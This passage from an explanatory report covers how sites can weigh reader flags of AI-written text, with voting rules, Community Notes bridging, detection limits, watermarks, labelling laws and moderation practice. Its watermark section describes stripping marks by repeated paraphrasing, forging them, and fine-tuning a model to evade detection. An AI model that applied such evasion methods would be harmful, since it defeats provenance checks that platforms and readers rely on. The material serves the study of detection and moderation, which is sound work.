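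Another rule, from Prelec and colleagues, is meant to find the correct answer even when most people are wrong. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer, and the rule picks the answer that is more common than people predicted. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) explains it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect many others to say yes, so "yes" gets fewer votes than predicted and "no" gets more.

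For a suspected post, readers would say "AI" or "human" and estimate what share of others will say "AI". Suppose that 60% say "AI" and predict that 80% of readers will say the same, while the 40% who say "human" predict that 67.5% will say "AI". The average prediction is 75%, but only 60% said "AI", so the rule's answer is "human", against the majority. This suits cases in which a few readers know that people mistake formal human writing for AI text.

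The rule doesn't help when all readers trust the same false cue, because they also correctly predict that others trust it, and the actual and expected shares match. The rule is also easy to attack. If 90 honest readers expect 35% of readers to say "AI" and only 30% do, the verdict is "human". Adding ten accounts that say "AI" but predict that 0% of others will do so raises the actual share to 37% and lowers the expected share to 31.5%, which changes the verdict to "AI".

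### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Bridging counts a verdict only when people who usually disagree support it. The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes adding context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Meta has adopted X's algorithm for its own version.

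The algorithm, a form of matrix factorisation, predicts each rating as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the rater usually is, and i_n is how helpful the note is to raters in general. The term f_u is the rater's viewpoint, as a position on a line, and f_n is the note's slant along the same line. The program finds the values that best predict all the ratings, without any labels for raters' views, so it places raters who tend to disagree far apart. According to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), the line usually corresponds to politics.

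For a single note, the calculation amounts to plotting ratings against raters' viewpoints, after subtracting each rater's usual generosity, and fitting a straight line. The line's slope is the note's slant, and its height at the middle of the viewpoint scale is the note's helpfulness. X requires a helpfulness of at least 0.40 and a slant between −0.5 and 0.5, along with other checks.

Suppose raters at position +0.5 rate a note 0.7 above their usual level on average, and raters at −0.5 rate it 0.3 below. The line has a height of 0.2 in the middle and a slope of 1, so X does not publish the note. The result is the same if three-quarters of the raters come from the first group, because extra raters at the same position don't move the line. If both groups rate a note 0.7 above their usual level, the line has a height of 0.7 and a slope of 0, and the note passes.

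If only one group rates a note, many lines fit the ratings. The program chooses among them by penalising large values, and it penalises helpfulness five times as heavily as slant. When every rater is at +0.5 and rates the note +0.7, the note gets a helpfulness of about 0.3 and a slant above 0.7, so it fails both tests.

#### Accuracy and delay

Published notes are mostly accurate. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, cites research in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. But X publishes only 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the original post. By the time a note appears, the post has typically had about 80% of its engagement.

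Much of the delay comes from a preference for caution. The program behaves as if each note started with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness, so

helpfulness = average × k ÷ (k + 9)

where k is the number of ratings and the average is what those ratings say once generosity and viewpoint are removed. A note with an average of 0.7 needs 12 ratings to reach 0.40, and one with an average of 0.5 needs 36. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met all of the main algorithm's other conditions and found that a third had a high enough average and lacked only volume. Many of these never get more ratings.

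Good notes also go unpublished because people disagree. Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* that notes on contentious political subjects rarely reach consensus, even when the facts are clear.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated notes whose true helpfulness they knew. When every rater rated every note, the program failed to publish 1.3% of the helpful ones. When ratings were as sparse as on the real site, it failed to publish more than 40% under every condition they tried, although all the raters were honest. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of the published ones were unhelpful. Simulated raters are simpler than real ones, so the direction of these results is more trustworthy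 than the exact figures.

#### Manipulation

Bridging makes one-sided campaigns much harder, because a thousand supporters with the same viewpoint achieve little. It does not stop a group whose accounts pretend to hold different views. The system infers an account's viewpoint entirely from its past ratings, so a group can again earn trust in order to misuse it, by building up rating histories on both sides and then having all its accounts support the same note.

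Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes, measured how vulnerable the basic algorithm is to coordinated ratings. Fewer than ten such ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median helpfulness scores over the threshold, and 27% to 32% of all notes below it. They estimated the cost at about $30 per note, mostly for phone numbers to verify the accounts. This method did not work on notes that the crowd had clearly rejected. The estimates leave out X's other safeguards, such as detecting accounts that often rate the same notes, and the extra ratings that a note attracts once it is public.

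Selvam and colleagues also designed a defence, which X now uses. It recalculates each note's score using only ratings that X requested from a sample of contributors, and it blocks the note if the two scores differ too much. If X asks 1% of contributors, an attacker needs about 100 times as many accounts. A site could similarly ask randomly chosen readers whether a suspected post is AI-generated. This would also collect votes that the post is human-written, which a flag button does not.

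Hostile raters can also keep good notes from being published. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, once about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, even without coordinating, no helpful notes were published and every published note was unhelpful. X's code removes raters whose ratings often disagree with the final outcome, but at about 12% the hostile raters began to determine that outcome. Measuring reliability by agreement with the crowd's own verdict fails here for the same reason as in the example with 20 posts.

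An easier publication rule makes it harder for a few accounts to block a note but easier for them to get one published. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note as soon as the evidence for it is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for five notes that X has already published. Replayed on X's data, the rule added 35,945 notes, which randomly sampled raters liked about as much as the notes that only X's system published. A single established account could then block 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%, but five accounts together could get 17.7% of their targets published, up from 4.0%. For an "AI" label, publishing a bad note would mean falsely accusing a human author, and blocking a good one would mean missing an AI post. A site that cares most about honest authors should therefore prefer X's slower rule.

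#### Combining bridging with weights

After adjusting for viewpoint, X's basic model gives all raters equal influence on a note's helpfulness score. Goyal and colleagues add one number per rater, which measures how closely that person's ratings follow helpfulness after adjusting for the rater's generosity and viewpoint. Raters with a higher number count for more. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 American presidential election, this version needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the basic model's accuracy.

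Goyal and colleagues also explain why the Dawid–Skene method is not enough on its own. A method that treats consistency as reliability would give a high weight to a partisan who always votes the same way. Removing the effect of viewpoint first avoids this, but it does not remove mistakes that people of all viewpoints share, because those look exactly like agreement about quality.

Bridging also lets AI make proposals while people make the decisions. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that one AI writer now produces 52% of the notes shown on X, though human raters still decide which notes appear. A site could similarly use a detector to nominate posts and leave the verdict to readers.

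### Whether disagreement about AI has sides

Bridging only works if people disagree along a stable dividing line. Augenstein and colleagues note that platforms don't really define "diverse perspectives" and only measure how often people have disagreed before. On X, that measure mostly picks out political differences. It may not pick out anything useful among people who flag AI text.

In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected more than 150,000 X posts with misleading images or videos and compared the notes on them.

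| Videos | Posts on which raters reached a verdict | Notes rated helpful | Hours until first note |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 36.2% | 81.4% | 11.3 |
| Edited | 29.9% | 71.2% | 9.8 |
| Real, but misleadingly captioned | 29.5% | 71.1% | 9.1 |

People with different views agree that a video is AI-generated more readily than they agree about other kinds of misleading video. For images the difference almost disappeared, with agreement rates of 30.5% for AI-generated images and 30.4% for edited ones. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that visible errors and links to checking tools make agreement easier. Plain text offers fewer of both. They sorted the posts using keywords and a language model, and for AI videos the results matched a manual check 87% of the time. The table shows only how often raters agreed, and people with different views can agree on a mistake.

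Politics probably shapes some accusations. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of reactions to suspected deepfakes in Sudan, found that people often rejected fakes because they opposed the fakes' politics, not because they were good at spotting them. If the same happens with text, requiring agreement across political lines would filter out accusations that readers make because they dislike the argument. Attitudes to AI are another possible dividing line, since the Reddit communities for and against AI are openly hostile to each other. Requiring both camps to flag a post as AI would stop either from using flags to attack its opponents.

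However, some disagreements about AI text are between skilled and unskilled readers rather than between camps. Bridging handles these badly because it treats skill as a viewpoint and balances it against unskilled readers' guesses. Suppose the program placed Russell and colleagues' experts at one end of the line and the non-experts at the other. The height in the middle would be roughly the average of the two groups' flagging rates, which is 75% for a GPT-4o article and 28% for a human one. The experts' rates alone, 93% and 4%, separate the two far better.

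Other disagreements come from the setting. If people flag writing that doesn't suit its setting, as Morgenstern and colleagues argue, the same person's position on the line would change with what they were reading. Selvam and colleagues warn that a model with more lines can pick up differences in style, tone or humour that don't correspond to real divisions of opinion.

Bridging also needs a lot of data. X's public records up to January 2025 contained 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes, or about 69 per note, and people rated notes as unhelpful as well as helpful. A forum where a suspected post gets three flags and no opposing votes doesn't have enough data to fit a bridging model.

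### The designs compared

| Design | What it needs | What it resists | Where it fails | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds weights | Each reader's two error rates | Crowds of weak or new accounts | Shared mistakes, changing skill | AI text, with detectors as the voters |
| Bridging | Many ratings in both directions | One-sided campaigns | Mistakes shared by both sides, accounts posing as both sides | Notes on X, including notes about AI images and videos |
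| Bridging with rater weights | The same | Careless raters, simple coordinated attacks | Mistakes shared by all sides | Notes on X and simulated attacks |
| Hidden test items | Posts of known origin | Careless flaggers, shared false rules | Attackers who behave until it matters | Other labelling tasks |
| Learning from reviews | Correct verdicts from reviewers | People who are consistently wrong | Reviewers' own mistakes | Simulated flags on fake news |
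| Dawid–Skene | Many verdicts per reader | People who answer at random | A majority with the same false rule | Other labelling tasks |
| Clusters plus a few checks | Random assignment, some known answers | A colluding majority | Too few ratings | Mathematical proof |
| Peer prediction | Verdicts from several readers per post | Careless reporting | Collusion, shared false rules | Mainly theory |
| Surprisingly popular answer | A verdict and a prediction from each reader | False beliefs that a minority sees through | Coordinated false predictions | Questions of fact, rankings |

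The first row needs a qualification. *FIBER* (2026), a study of AI-text detection, compares its own method with equal and weighted votes among 14 detectors, which, unlike some human flaggers, don't act on grudges or open extra accounts. Russell and colleagues measured the readers' error rates used for the weights, but they pooled their experts by simple majority and did not test a weighted vote. The notes about AI videos come closest to real flags because ordinary users wrote and rated them, but they concern pictures rather than prose.

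Testing these rules on AI text would require a record of who flagged each post and whether a person or AI wrote it. Wikipedia's tags show who flagged a page but not who or what wrote it. A site could build such a record by having several hundred readers judge a few hundred posts of known origin, then apply every rule in the table to the same verdicts.

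## What better generators do to the evidence

Data on how well readers judged posts of known origin would go out of date, because it would cover only the models that wrote those posts. If newer models write more like people, even a perfect judge has less evidence for telling human and AI writing apart. Statisticians can quantify this by measuring how much the two differ.

### The limit on judging by text alone

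If 1% of human posts and 3% of AI posts contain the word "delve", the gap for the set of posts containing it is two percentage points. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest such gap for any possible set of texts. It is 0 if people and models write each text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both.

The texts that a detector flags are also a set. The share of AI texts in that set is the true-positive rate and the share of human texts is the false-positive rate, so the gap between the two rates can't exceed the largest possible gap:

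true-positive rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV

When the total variation distance between human and AI text is 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of AI texts. To catch 80%, it must wrongly flag at least 60% of human texts. The same limit applies to readers who see only the text and to any vote among them, because a vote also sorts texts into flagged and unflagged. Weighting votes or using bridging algorithms can improve a crowd's accuracy only up to this limit.

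Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a related bound on overall accuracy, measured as the chance that a detector scores a random AI text above a random human one:

overall accuracy ≤ ½ + TV − TV² ÷ 2

This is the area under the highest curve the first bound allows, with true-positive rates plotted against false-positive rates. At a distance of 0.2, the area is 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector can catch 90% of AI text while wrongly flagging 1% of human text only if the distance is at least 0.89.

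The formulas are not in dispute, but the prediction that detection will get harder also assumes that better models shrink the distance between AI and human text, and the evidence for that is limited. Sadasivan and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial language and compared four sizes of GPT-2 with the kind of web text it had learned from. In both cases, larger models came closer to the text they were imitating. But GPT-2 learned only to imitate web text. Companies train chatbots further, to give the answers they want, so a more capable chatbot won't necessarily write more like an ordinary person.

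### How more text helps

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a judge often has more than one text. For example, someone who suspects a Twitter account of being a bot can read all its posts. If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is above zero for one post, it approaches 1 for a collection of independent posts from the same source as the collection grows. The number of posts needed is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ TV², so halving the distance for one post quadruples the number needed.

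If a phrase appears in 60% of AI posts and 40% of human posts, and nothing else distinguishes them, the distance for one post is 0.2. The table shows what happens if a moderator counts how many of an account's posts contain the phrase.

| Posts read | Posts with the phrase needed for a flag | Human accounts wrongly flagged | AI accounts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 20 | 14 | 0.6% | 25% |
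| 50 | 29 | 0.8% | 67% |
| 100 | 52 | 1.0% | 96% |

A cue that is almost useless for judging one post identifies nearly every AI account after 100 posts. Chakraborty and colleagues found a similar effect in real text, though from much older models. A simple classifier's overall accuracy rose from 73% to 97% when it judged two passages from the same source together. They also show that detection requires more text when the passages resemble one another, just as correlated votes provide less information than independent ones.

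The table assumes that every human account uses the phrase at the same rate, which is the assumption most likely to hurt an honest author. A person who happens to use it in 60% of posts has a 96% chance of being wrongly flagged after 100 posts. More text only makes the moderator surer of the mistake. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* expresses the general problem as a lower limit on false accusations:

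average false-positive rate ≥ share of writers close to AI × (true-positive rate − their distance from AI)

If 10% of writers are within 0.05 of AI writing, a detector that catches 80% of AI text must wrongly flag at least 7.5% of human texts. Keeping every writer's risk of a false flag below 1% would mean catching at most 6% of AI text. These numbers are only the paper's illustration, and they don't fit the best detectors on ordinary English documents. Pangram's results in the December test imply that writers that close to AI wrote at most about one in 3,000 of the human documents. Such writers could be much more common in settings the test did not cover.

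An account's history offers human authors some protection. A moderator can compare recent posts with what the same person wrote before ChatGPT, or at least before the suspicion arose. If someone has always written formally, their posts will look the same in both periods. A sudden change in style is better evidence of AI use than a high score, although a new subject or a grammar checker could also cause that change.

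None of this helps with a single short comment. People and chatbots are about equally likely to write "Thanks, that fixed it", so the distance between human and AI text is close to zero, and there is no other text to judge.

Mixed authorship makes detection harder in a different way, by diluting the evidence. If someone writes 80 posts and has a chatbot write 20, the phrase in the example will appear in about 44 of the 100, and the account has only about a 6% chance of being flagged. Even a correct verdict on the whole account wouldn't show which 20 posts the chatbot wrote. Dilution also happens within a single text. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) gives a bound in which the effect of extra length is proportional to the square of the share that is not human-like, so a text that is half human-like has to be four times as long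 as one with no human-like part to give the same assurance.

### Why detection improved anyway

So far, detection has improved along with the models. Desai and colleagues gave the same 860 documents to 72 models released since July 2024. GPT-4o (2024) identified who wrote the prose 55% of the time, GPT-5.2 (2025) 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 (late 2026) 94%. Because the documents stayed the same, these results show that the judges got better, but don't measure whether new AI text is harder to recognise. A separate test used 200 stories that people published or models wrote after the judges' training data ended, including stories by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Accuracy on these was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction.

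These results also set a minimum for the distance. Any detector's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate is the gap for the set of texts it flags, so the total variation distance must be at least that large. GPT-6.1 Sol's results on the full set of documents imply a distance of about 0.99 or more for those documents. Some of that may come from quirks of the collections, like the special space character that misled a Czech detector. But the distance can't be anywhere near 0.2 for long documents that a chatbot wrote in its usual style.

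The theory and the record can both be right because the bounds apply to the best possible detector. The detectors of 2023 were far below that limit, so they had room to improve even if it was falling. The limit also varies with the kind of text. Dawkins and colleagues found that a little fine-tuning on ordinary tweets makes GPT-4o's posts harder for readers to recognise. Someone who wants to avoid detection can do the same, while most people paste in whatever the chatbot gives them.

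Models also have recognisable styles. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Opus 5.5 could name the company behind 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but no model got above 35% for the other eight laboratories. Opus 5.5 often mistook text from Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's. Human readers have trouble because these styles change. Russell and colleagues' experts looked for "testament" and "crucial" in the AI writing of late 2024. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026) gave the construction "this isn't [X], it's [Y]" and the word "quietly" as typical signs. A company can retrain its detector when the signs change, but a reader who gets no feedback keeps using the old ones.

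Most readers therefore detect AI text less well than the limit allows. On the same GPT-4o articles, the gap between true and false positive rates was 89 points for the experts and 5 for the non-experts, who missed available evidence. If the distance does shrink, readers can keep catching as much AI text as before only by falsely accusing more human authors. The growing suspicion on r/RealOrAI looks similar, though nobody has shown that better generators caused it.

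### Watermarks

A text watermark makes AI writing easier to recognise without changing how it reads. A model normally picks at random among several good next words. An early scheme, which Sadasivan and colleagues tested, uses a secret key and the preceding word to sort the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and makes the model favour green ones. The lists change at every step, so readers see nothing odd, but anyone with the key can rebuild them and count the green words.

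If half the vocabulary is green at each step, a person who doesn't know the key will use about 100 green tokens in a text of 200, and would reach 130 by chance less than once in 50,000 texts. A 20-token text would reach the same proportion, 13 green tokens, by chance about one time in eight. Li Chen and Kim, who designed a similar watermark, point out that the false-positive rate shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer.

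This evidence is fairer to authors than evidence from style because the key does not depend on how anyone writes. Someone who writes formally or is not a native speaker should match it by chance no more often than anybody else.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. It replaces the random number that would otherwise settle each word choice with the key and the last few words, without favouring particular words. The mark is weak where there is little choice of words, as in facts, code and short passages, and it attaches only to words that Claude chose. If Claude corrects the grammar of a human draft, there may be too few changes to detect, but a translation by Claude carries the mark throughout. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude only to clean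 up, translate or format a release could mark it as AI. The warning is sound for translation and heavy editing, but less so for proofreading. A detected mark shows only that Claude probably processed the text at some point.

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) summarises some test results that OpenAI has published for its own watermark. With a 1% false-positive target, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones, but in far fewer mathematics passages. When a quarter of the words were changed, it found the mark in only 17%. Anthropic had published no error rates when The Next Web (2026) examined its plans in August.

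Rewriting a text can remove its watermark. In the 2023 experiments, repeated paraphrasing by another model cut detection of the early scheme from 99.3% to 9.7% on passages of about 300 tokens. The Next Web concludes that the mark "catches the honest and misses the deliberate". That is a little too strong, since many spammers don't rewrite anything, but someone who has Claude translate their own essay is more likely to end up with a marked text than someone determined to deceive readers.

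People can also fake a watermark. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that someone who studies enough of a model's output can learn part of the pattern and write text that the detector attributes to the model. It would be simpler to have a watermarked model rewrite an innocent author's post and present the copy as the original. The researchers describe a similar attack on detectors that search a database of everything a model has written. A teacher could have the model paraphrase a student's essay, and the student's own version would then match the database. A site should therefore test the text that the author posted, never a copy that an accuser supplies.

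### Signed records of origin

Images, audio and other files can carry a signed record of how they were made and edited. The usual standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and AI companies, camera makers and photo editors use it. The software that makes or edits a file adds to the record what it did and signs it with a private key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check who signed the file and whether it has changed since.

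*Who Wrote This?* notes that a valid signature is strong evidence of who signed a record, but weaker evidence that the record is true or complete. Someone could point a signing camera at an AI image on a screen and get a genuine record of a photograph. The record is also much easier to lose than to forge. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, converting a file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can remove the record.

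Since May 2026, OpenAI has put both a SynthID watermark and a C2PA record in its images, so the watermark may survive if the record is lost. Pasting text into a forum comment carries over only the words, so there is no file to hold a record. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer free public tools for checking files, but an ordinary forum moderator doesn't qualify for either company's text detector. OpenAI gives its detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations. Anthropic limits its own to bodies such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and universities, and to some companies that have to check their own Claude output.

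A missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote something. The text may be too short, come from a model that adds no watermark, or have lost its watermark in editing or translation. Each company's key detects only that company's watermark. Anthropic applies watermarking worldwide, but OpenAI turns it on by default only for users in the European Union, so a ChatGPT post written in Brazil will normally have none.

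### Where the law requires marks

The European Union has the broadest marking duty that covers text. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark its text, images, audio and video in machine-readable form. The duty now also covers systems that were already on the market, which had until December 2 to comply, as Ball (2026) explains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*. CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, also describes a rule requiring companies that use AI to label AI-generated content on matters of public interest unless a person has genuinely reviewed it.

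About 190 organisations have signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content, but United Nations University reports that it exempts text of under 200 tokens. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, puts that at roughly 150 words and says the drafters discussed the threshold with the main providers. Most forum comments are shorter than 150 words, so the code exempts them.

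China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on September 1, 2025. They require visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and hidden labels in file metadata. A platform must label a post as AI-generated if its metadata says so, as possibly AI-generated if only the user says so, and as suspected if the platform finds other traces. The Measures also prohibit removing or forging labels with malicious intent. The three grades are a useful model for a site that receives flags, because readers can see how strong the evidence is.

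The United States has no federal duty to mark AI content. California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, applies from August 2, 2026 to generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users. They must put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, but not text, and offer a free tool for detecting them. From 2027, large platforms must also show users the origin data they find in files. A short English comment on an American forum is therefore outside both the Californian and the European marking rules.

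### Using flags to decide what to check

Watermark checks are scarce, and running one on every post would also produce false positives, so a site can use flags to choose which posts to check. In the worked example's two forums of 1,000 posts, readers flag 80% of AI posts and 5% of human ones. Suppose a watermark check finds a mark on 40% of the AI posts, because the rest have lost theirs or never had one, and wrongly reports a mark on 1% of human posts.

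| Forum | Posts checked | Marks found on AI posts | Marks wrongly reported on human posts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% AI | All 1,000 | 40 | 9 | 82% |
| 10% AI | 125 flagged | 32 | 0.5 | 99% |
| 1% AI | All 1,000 | 4 | 10 | 29% |
| 1% AI | 58 flagged | 3 | 0.5 | 87% |

Checking only flagged posts for watermarks takes an eighth of the work or less and makes a positive result much more reliable, but it misses watermarked posts that nobody flagged. The result is more reliable because flags and watermark checks fail for different reasons. A writer whose formal style attracts flags is no more likely than anyone else to produce text that matches a secret key by chance. A style-based detector would give less protection, because it may react to the same formal prose that made readers flag the post.

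The check doesn't settle cases where the mark is missing. On the first forum, 93 flagged posts would show no mark, and AI would have written about 48 of them. The probability that such a post is AI-made falls only from 64% to 52%, so a missing mark isn't enough to clear the author or justify a penalty.

The checks a moderator should make after a flag depend on the item. For an image, the moderator can check the C2PA record and try the companies' public tools in a minute, and a search for an earlier copy may find the original. For a text of several hundred words, a watermark test is worth requesting if the site can get access to one. If readers flag several posts by one account, especially without having seen each other's flags, the moderator has reason to compare the account's recent posts with its older ones. For a lone comment of 40 words, there is usually nothing further to check.

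## What a flag should set off, and how an author can answer it

Even after a moderator has run every worthwhile check, some doubt usually remains about who wrote a flagged post. Whether to act then depends on how likely it is that AI wrote the post and on how much worse it is to punish an honest author than to leave an AI post alone.

### How sure a site has to be

Let p be the probability that AI wrote the post. Penalising it does harm only if a person wrote it, so the average cost of a penalty is (1 − p) × H, where H is the harm of punishing a person. Leaving the post alone does harm only if AI wrote it, so the average cost of doing nothing is p × M, where M is the harm of missing an AI post. A penalty is the better choice when doing nothing costs more, which works out as

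p > H ÷ (H + M)

If wrongly punishing a person is 20 times as bad as missing an AI post, punishment is justified only when the probability of AI authorship is above 20 ÷ 21, or about 95%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, so a moderator who acts whenever AI authorship seems "more likely than not" treats a wrongful punishment as no worse than a missed AI post. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, which corresponds to a threshold of about 91%.

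The ratio depends on a site's values, so no experiment can supply it, and it changes with the action taken. The figures in this table are illustrative and set the benefit of removing one AI post at 1.

| Action | Harm if a person wrote the post | Benefit if AI wrote it | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private review | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Lower ranking | 2 | 0.8 | 71% |
| Visible label | 5 | 0.5 | 91% |
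| Removal | 20 | 1 | 95% |

A visible label needs almost as much certainty as removal, because it accuses the author in public and still leaves an AI post up. Ranking a post lower embarrasses nobody, but an author who never learns of it can't object, which is a reason to set its harm higher than 2.

In the worked example, one flag on the forum where AI writes 10% of posts raises the probability of AI authorship to 64%, enough only for a review. A second independent flag raises it to 97%, enough for removal. On the forum with 1% AI posts, removal takes three independent flags. Flags that share a cause provide less evidence, so the three correlated expert flags in the earlier example would only just reach the removal threshold.

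The estimate also has to be right for the author who was flagged. Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI posts and wrongly flags 0.5% of human posts. On the forum with 10% AI posts, 95% of its flags are right, which is barely enough to justify removal. If it wrongly flags 5% of human posts by non-native speakers, only 68% of its flags on their posts are right, so the same score justifies only a review.

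### LinkedIn

LinkedIn's main response is to rank posts lower. In May 2026, two months before it added the "Seems like AI slop" button, it announced that it would stop recommending generic posts beyond the author's own connections and followers, who can still see them. In early tests its system correctly flagged generic content 94% of the time, but The Next Web points out that the company published no false-positive rate. That rate greatly affects what share of the suppressed posts are generic. Suppose 30% of posts are generic and the system catches 94% of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other posts, 98% of the posts it suppresses are generic. If it wrongly flags 20%, only 67% are, which is below the threshold in the table.

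A flag alone does not suppress a LinkedIn post. SiliconANGLE's *LinkedIn cracks down on users posting 'AI slop' after previously encouraging it* (2026) reports that flags are one of several signals that inform the company's classifiers. CNN's *Even LinkedIn is getting tired of your AI-written posts* (2026) reports that a team of mostly former journalists and social media experts also helps train LinkedIn's model. Posts that the model marks as low-quality AI content are less likely to spread beyond the author's direct connections.

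Training on flags limits the power of any one flagger, but it can spread readers' mistakes. If thousands of readers flag formal human prose, a model trained on those flags may start to suppress formal posts that nobody has flagged. The experts' examples should reduce this effect, though LinkedIn has not said how much weight each source gets. Engadget's *LinkedIn says its AI slop button is working* notes that the company says it has safeguards against people using the button to target other members unfairly, but does not say what they are.

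The author receives a private notice, shown with the post's statistics, that some members thought the post seemed AI-generated. *Heads up* (Tilo, 2026) quotes two reasons from Hari Srinivasan, LinkedIn's chief product officer. He says that "AI and slop are not the same thing", and that people who refine their thoughts with AI want to know when they sound inauthentic. He also says that members should hear from real people instead of having a detector "review it and get it wrong". Ordinary readers are wrong more often than the best detectors, at least on long texts. But a private notice does little harm when it is mistaken, so it is a reasonable use of weak evidence.

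The notice is less helpful to an author whose post has also lost reach. LinkedIn has not explained how it decides that a post is slop, according to TechSpot, so the author can't tell whether the classifier or a lack of interest caused the drop.

Srinivasan reported that views of content LinkedIn classifies as slop had fallen by 40% within weeks. That figure measures how strongly the system suppresses its targets, and it would include views lost by any human-written posts the classifier mistook for slop. There is little sign so far that people are posting less AI text. Bloomberg's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026) reports that the share of posts GPTZero classed as AI rose from about 30% in March to 42% in July. Those figures cover the first weeks of the May policy but end as the button arrived.

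Pinterest lets each user limit the AI content in their own feed, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Can the apps stop AI slop?* An author whose work is mistaken for AI there loses only the readers who chose the filter. Snapchat no longer recommends videos made entirely with AI, but it exempts videos that people edited with its own AI tools, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*.

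### Hacker News and Wikipedia

Hacker News hides a post from most readers when enough established users flag it. Other established users can "vouch" for a hidden post, and enough vouches restore it. Vouching lets users vote against flags, which most flag buttons don't allow, but only people who have chosen to see hidden posts are likely to do it.

Hacker News bans AI-written comments, and in July 2026 users asked for a separate flag for AI-written articles. An ordinary flag there can mean that a post is spam, rude or off-topic, so a separate one would make the complaint clearer. It would probably also attract more accusations, and people whose articles are linked there often have no account they could use to respond.

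Wikipedia's editors can put a warning banner on a page, which leaves the page in place and names no author. Any editor who repairs the text can remove the banner. Since August 2025, administrators of the English edition have also been able to delete a page without the usual week of discussion if it clearly contains chatbot output that nobody checked. The signs they look for include messages addressed to the chatbot's user, references to works that don't exist, and nonsensical citations.

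These signs are much stronger evidence than style. Suppose one AI page in ten contains a leftover chatbot message, compared with one human page in 10,000. Finding such a message then multiplies the odds of AI authorship by 1,000, which raises a 1% probability to 91% and a 10% probability to 99%. Other people can also check these signs, and an author accused of inventing a reference can rebut the charge by producing the book. However, the rule would miss the other nine in ten AI pages, whose authors cleaned them up.

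### Reddit's volunteer moderators

On Reddit, unpaid moderators make most of these decisions for their own communities. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2025) interviewed 15 of them in the summer of 2023 for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, all from communities that restricted AI content. At that time, 4% of the communities the researchers examined had rules about AI, but among the largest 1% the figure was 20%.

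Some moderators already took mild steps first, as the threshold rule suggests. One from r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations, worried about banning someone who had not used AI and said, "we might have to watch someone for a bit of time." Waiting has little downside and gives moderators more posts to judge. A moderator of r/changemyview, a debating community, did not trust detectors and relied on several layers of checks. "We always try to talk to the user," the moderator said.

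That care takes time. Three moderators said AI had added to their workload, and one from r/AskHistorians pointed out that generating an answer takes seconds but reading and assessing one takes much longer. Seven moderators shared the work with ordinary members, who report suspicious posts. Reports can reach moderators privately, whereas a public accusation can start a quarrel. A moderator of a political community considered it uncivil to accuse other commenters of using AI.

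The moderators used methods similar to those of ordinary readers. Twelve of the 15 looked for telltale phrases or forms, six considered the account's history, and six pasted posts into detectors. One moderator found that a detector flagged every poem. Most were confident in their methods and unaware that these might be biased, which Lloyd and colleagues find concerning. Detectors have improved since 2023, but nothing suggests that volunteers' own judgement has. Seven moderators thought AI content had declined after their communities made rules against it, but they could judge only by the AI content they noticed.

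### The Stack Overflow dispute

The clearest conflict over these thresholds came at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Its moderators banned ChatGPT answers in December 2022, within days of its release, because plausible but wrong answers arrived faster than volunteers could check them. In late May 2023 the company that runs the site told moderators that in most cases they should stop removing posts and suspending users over suspected AI use. It argued that their methods produced too many false accusations and might be biased against people from particular countries.

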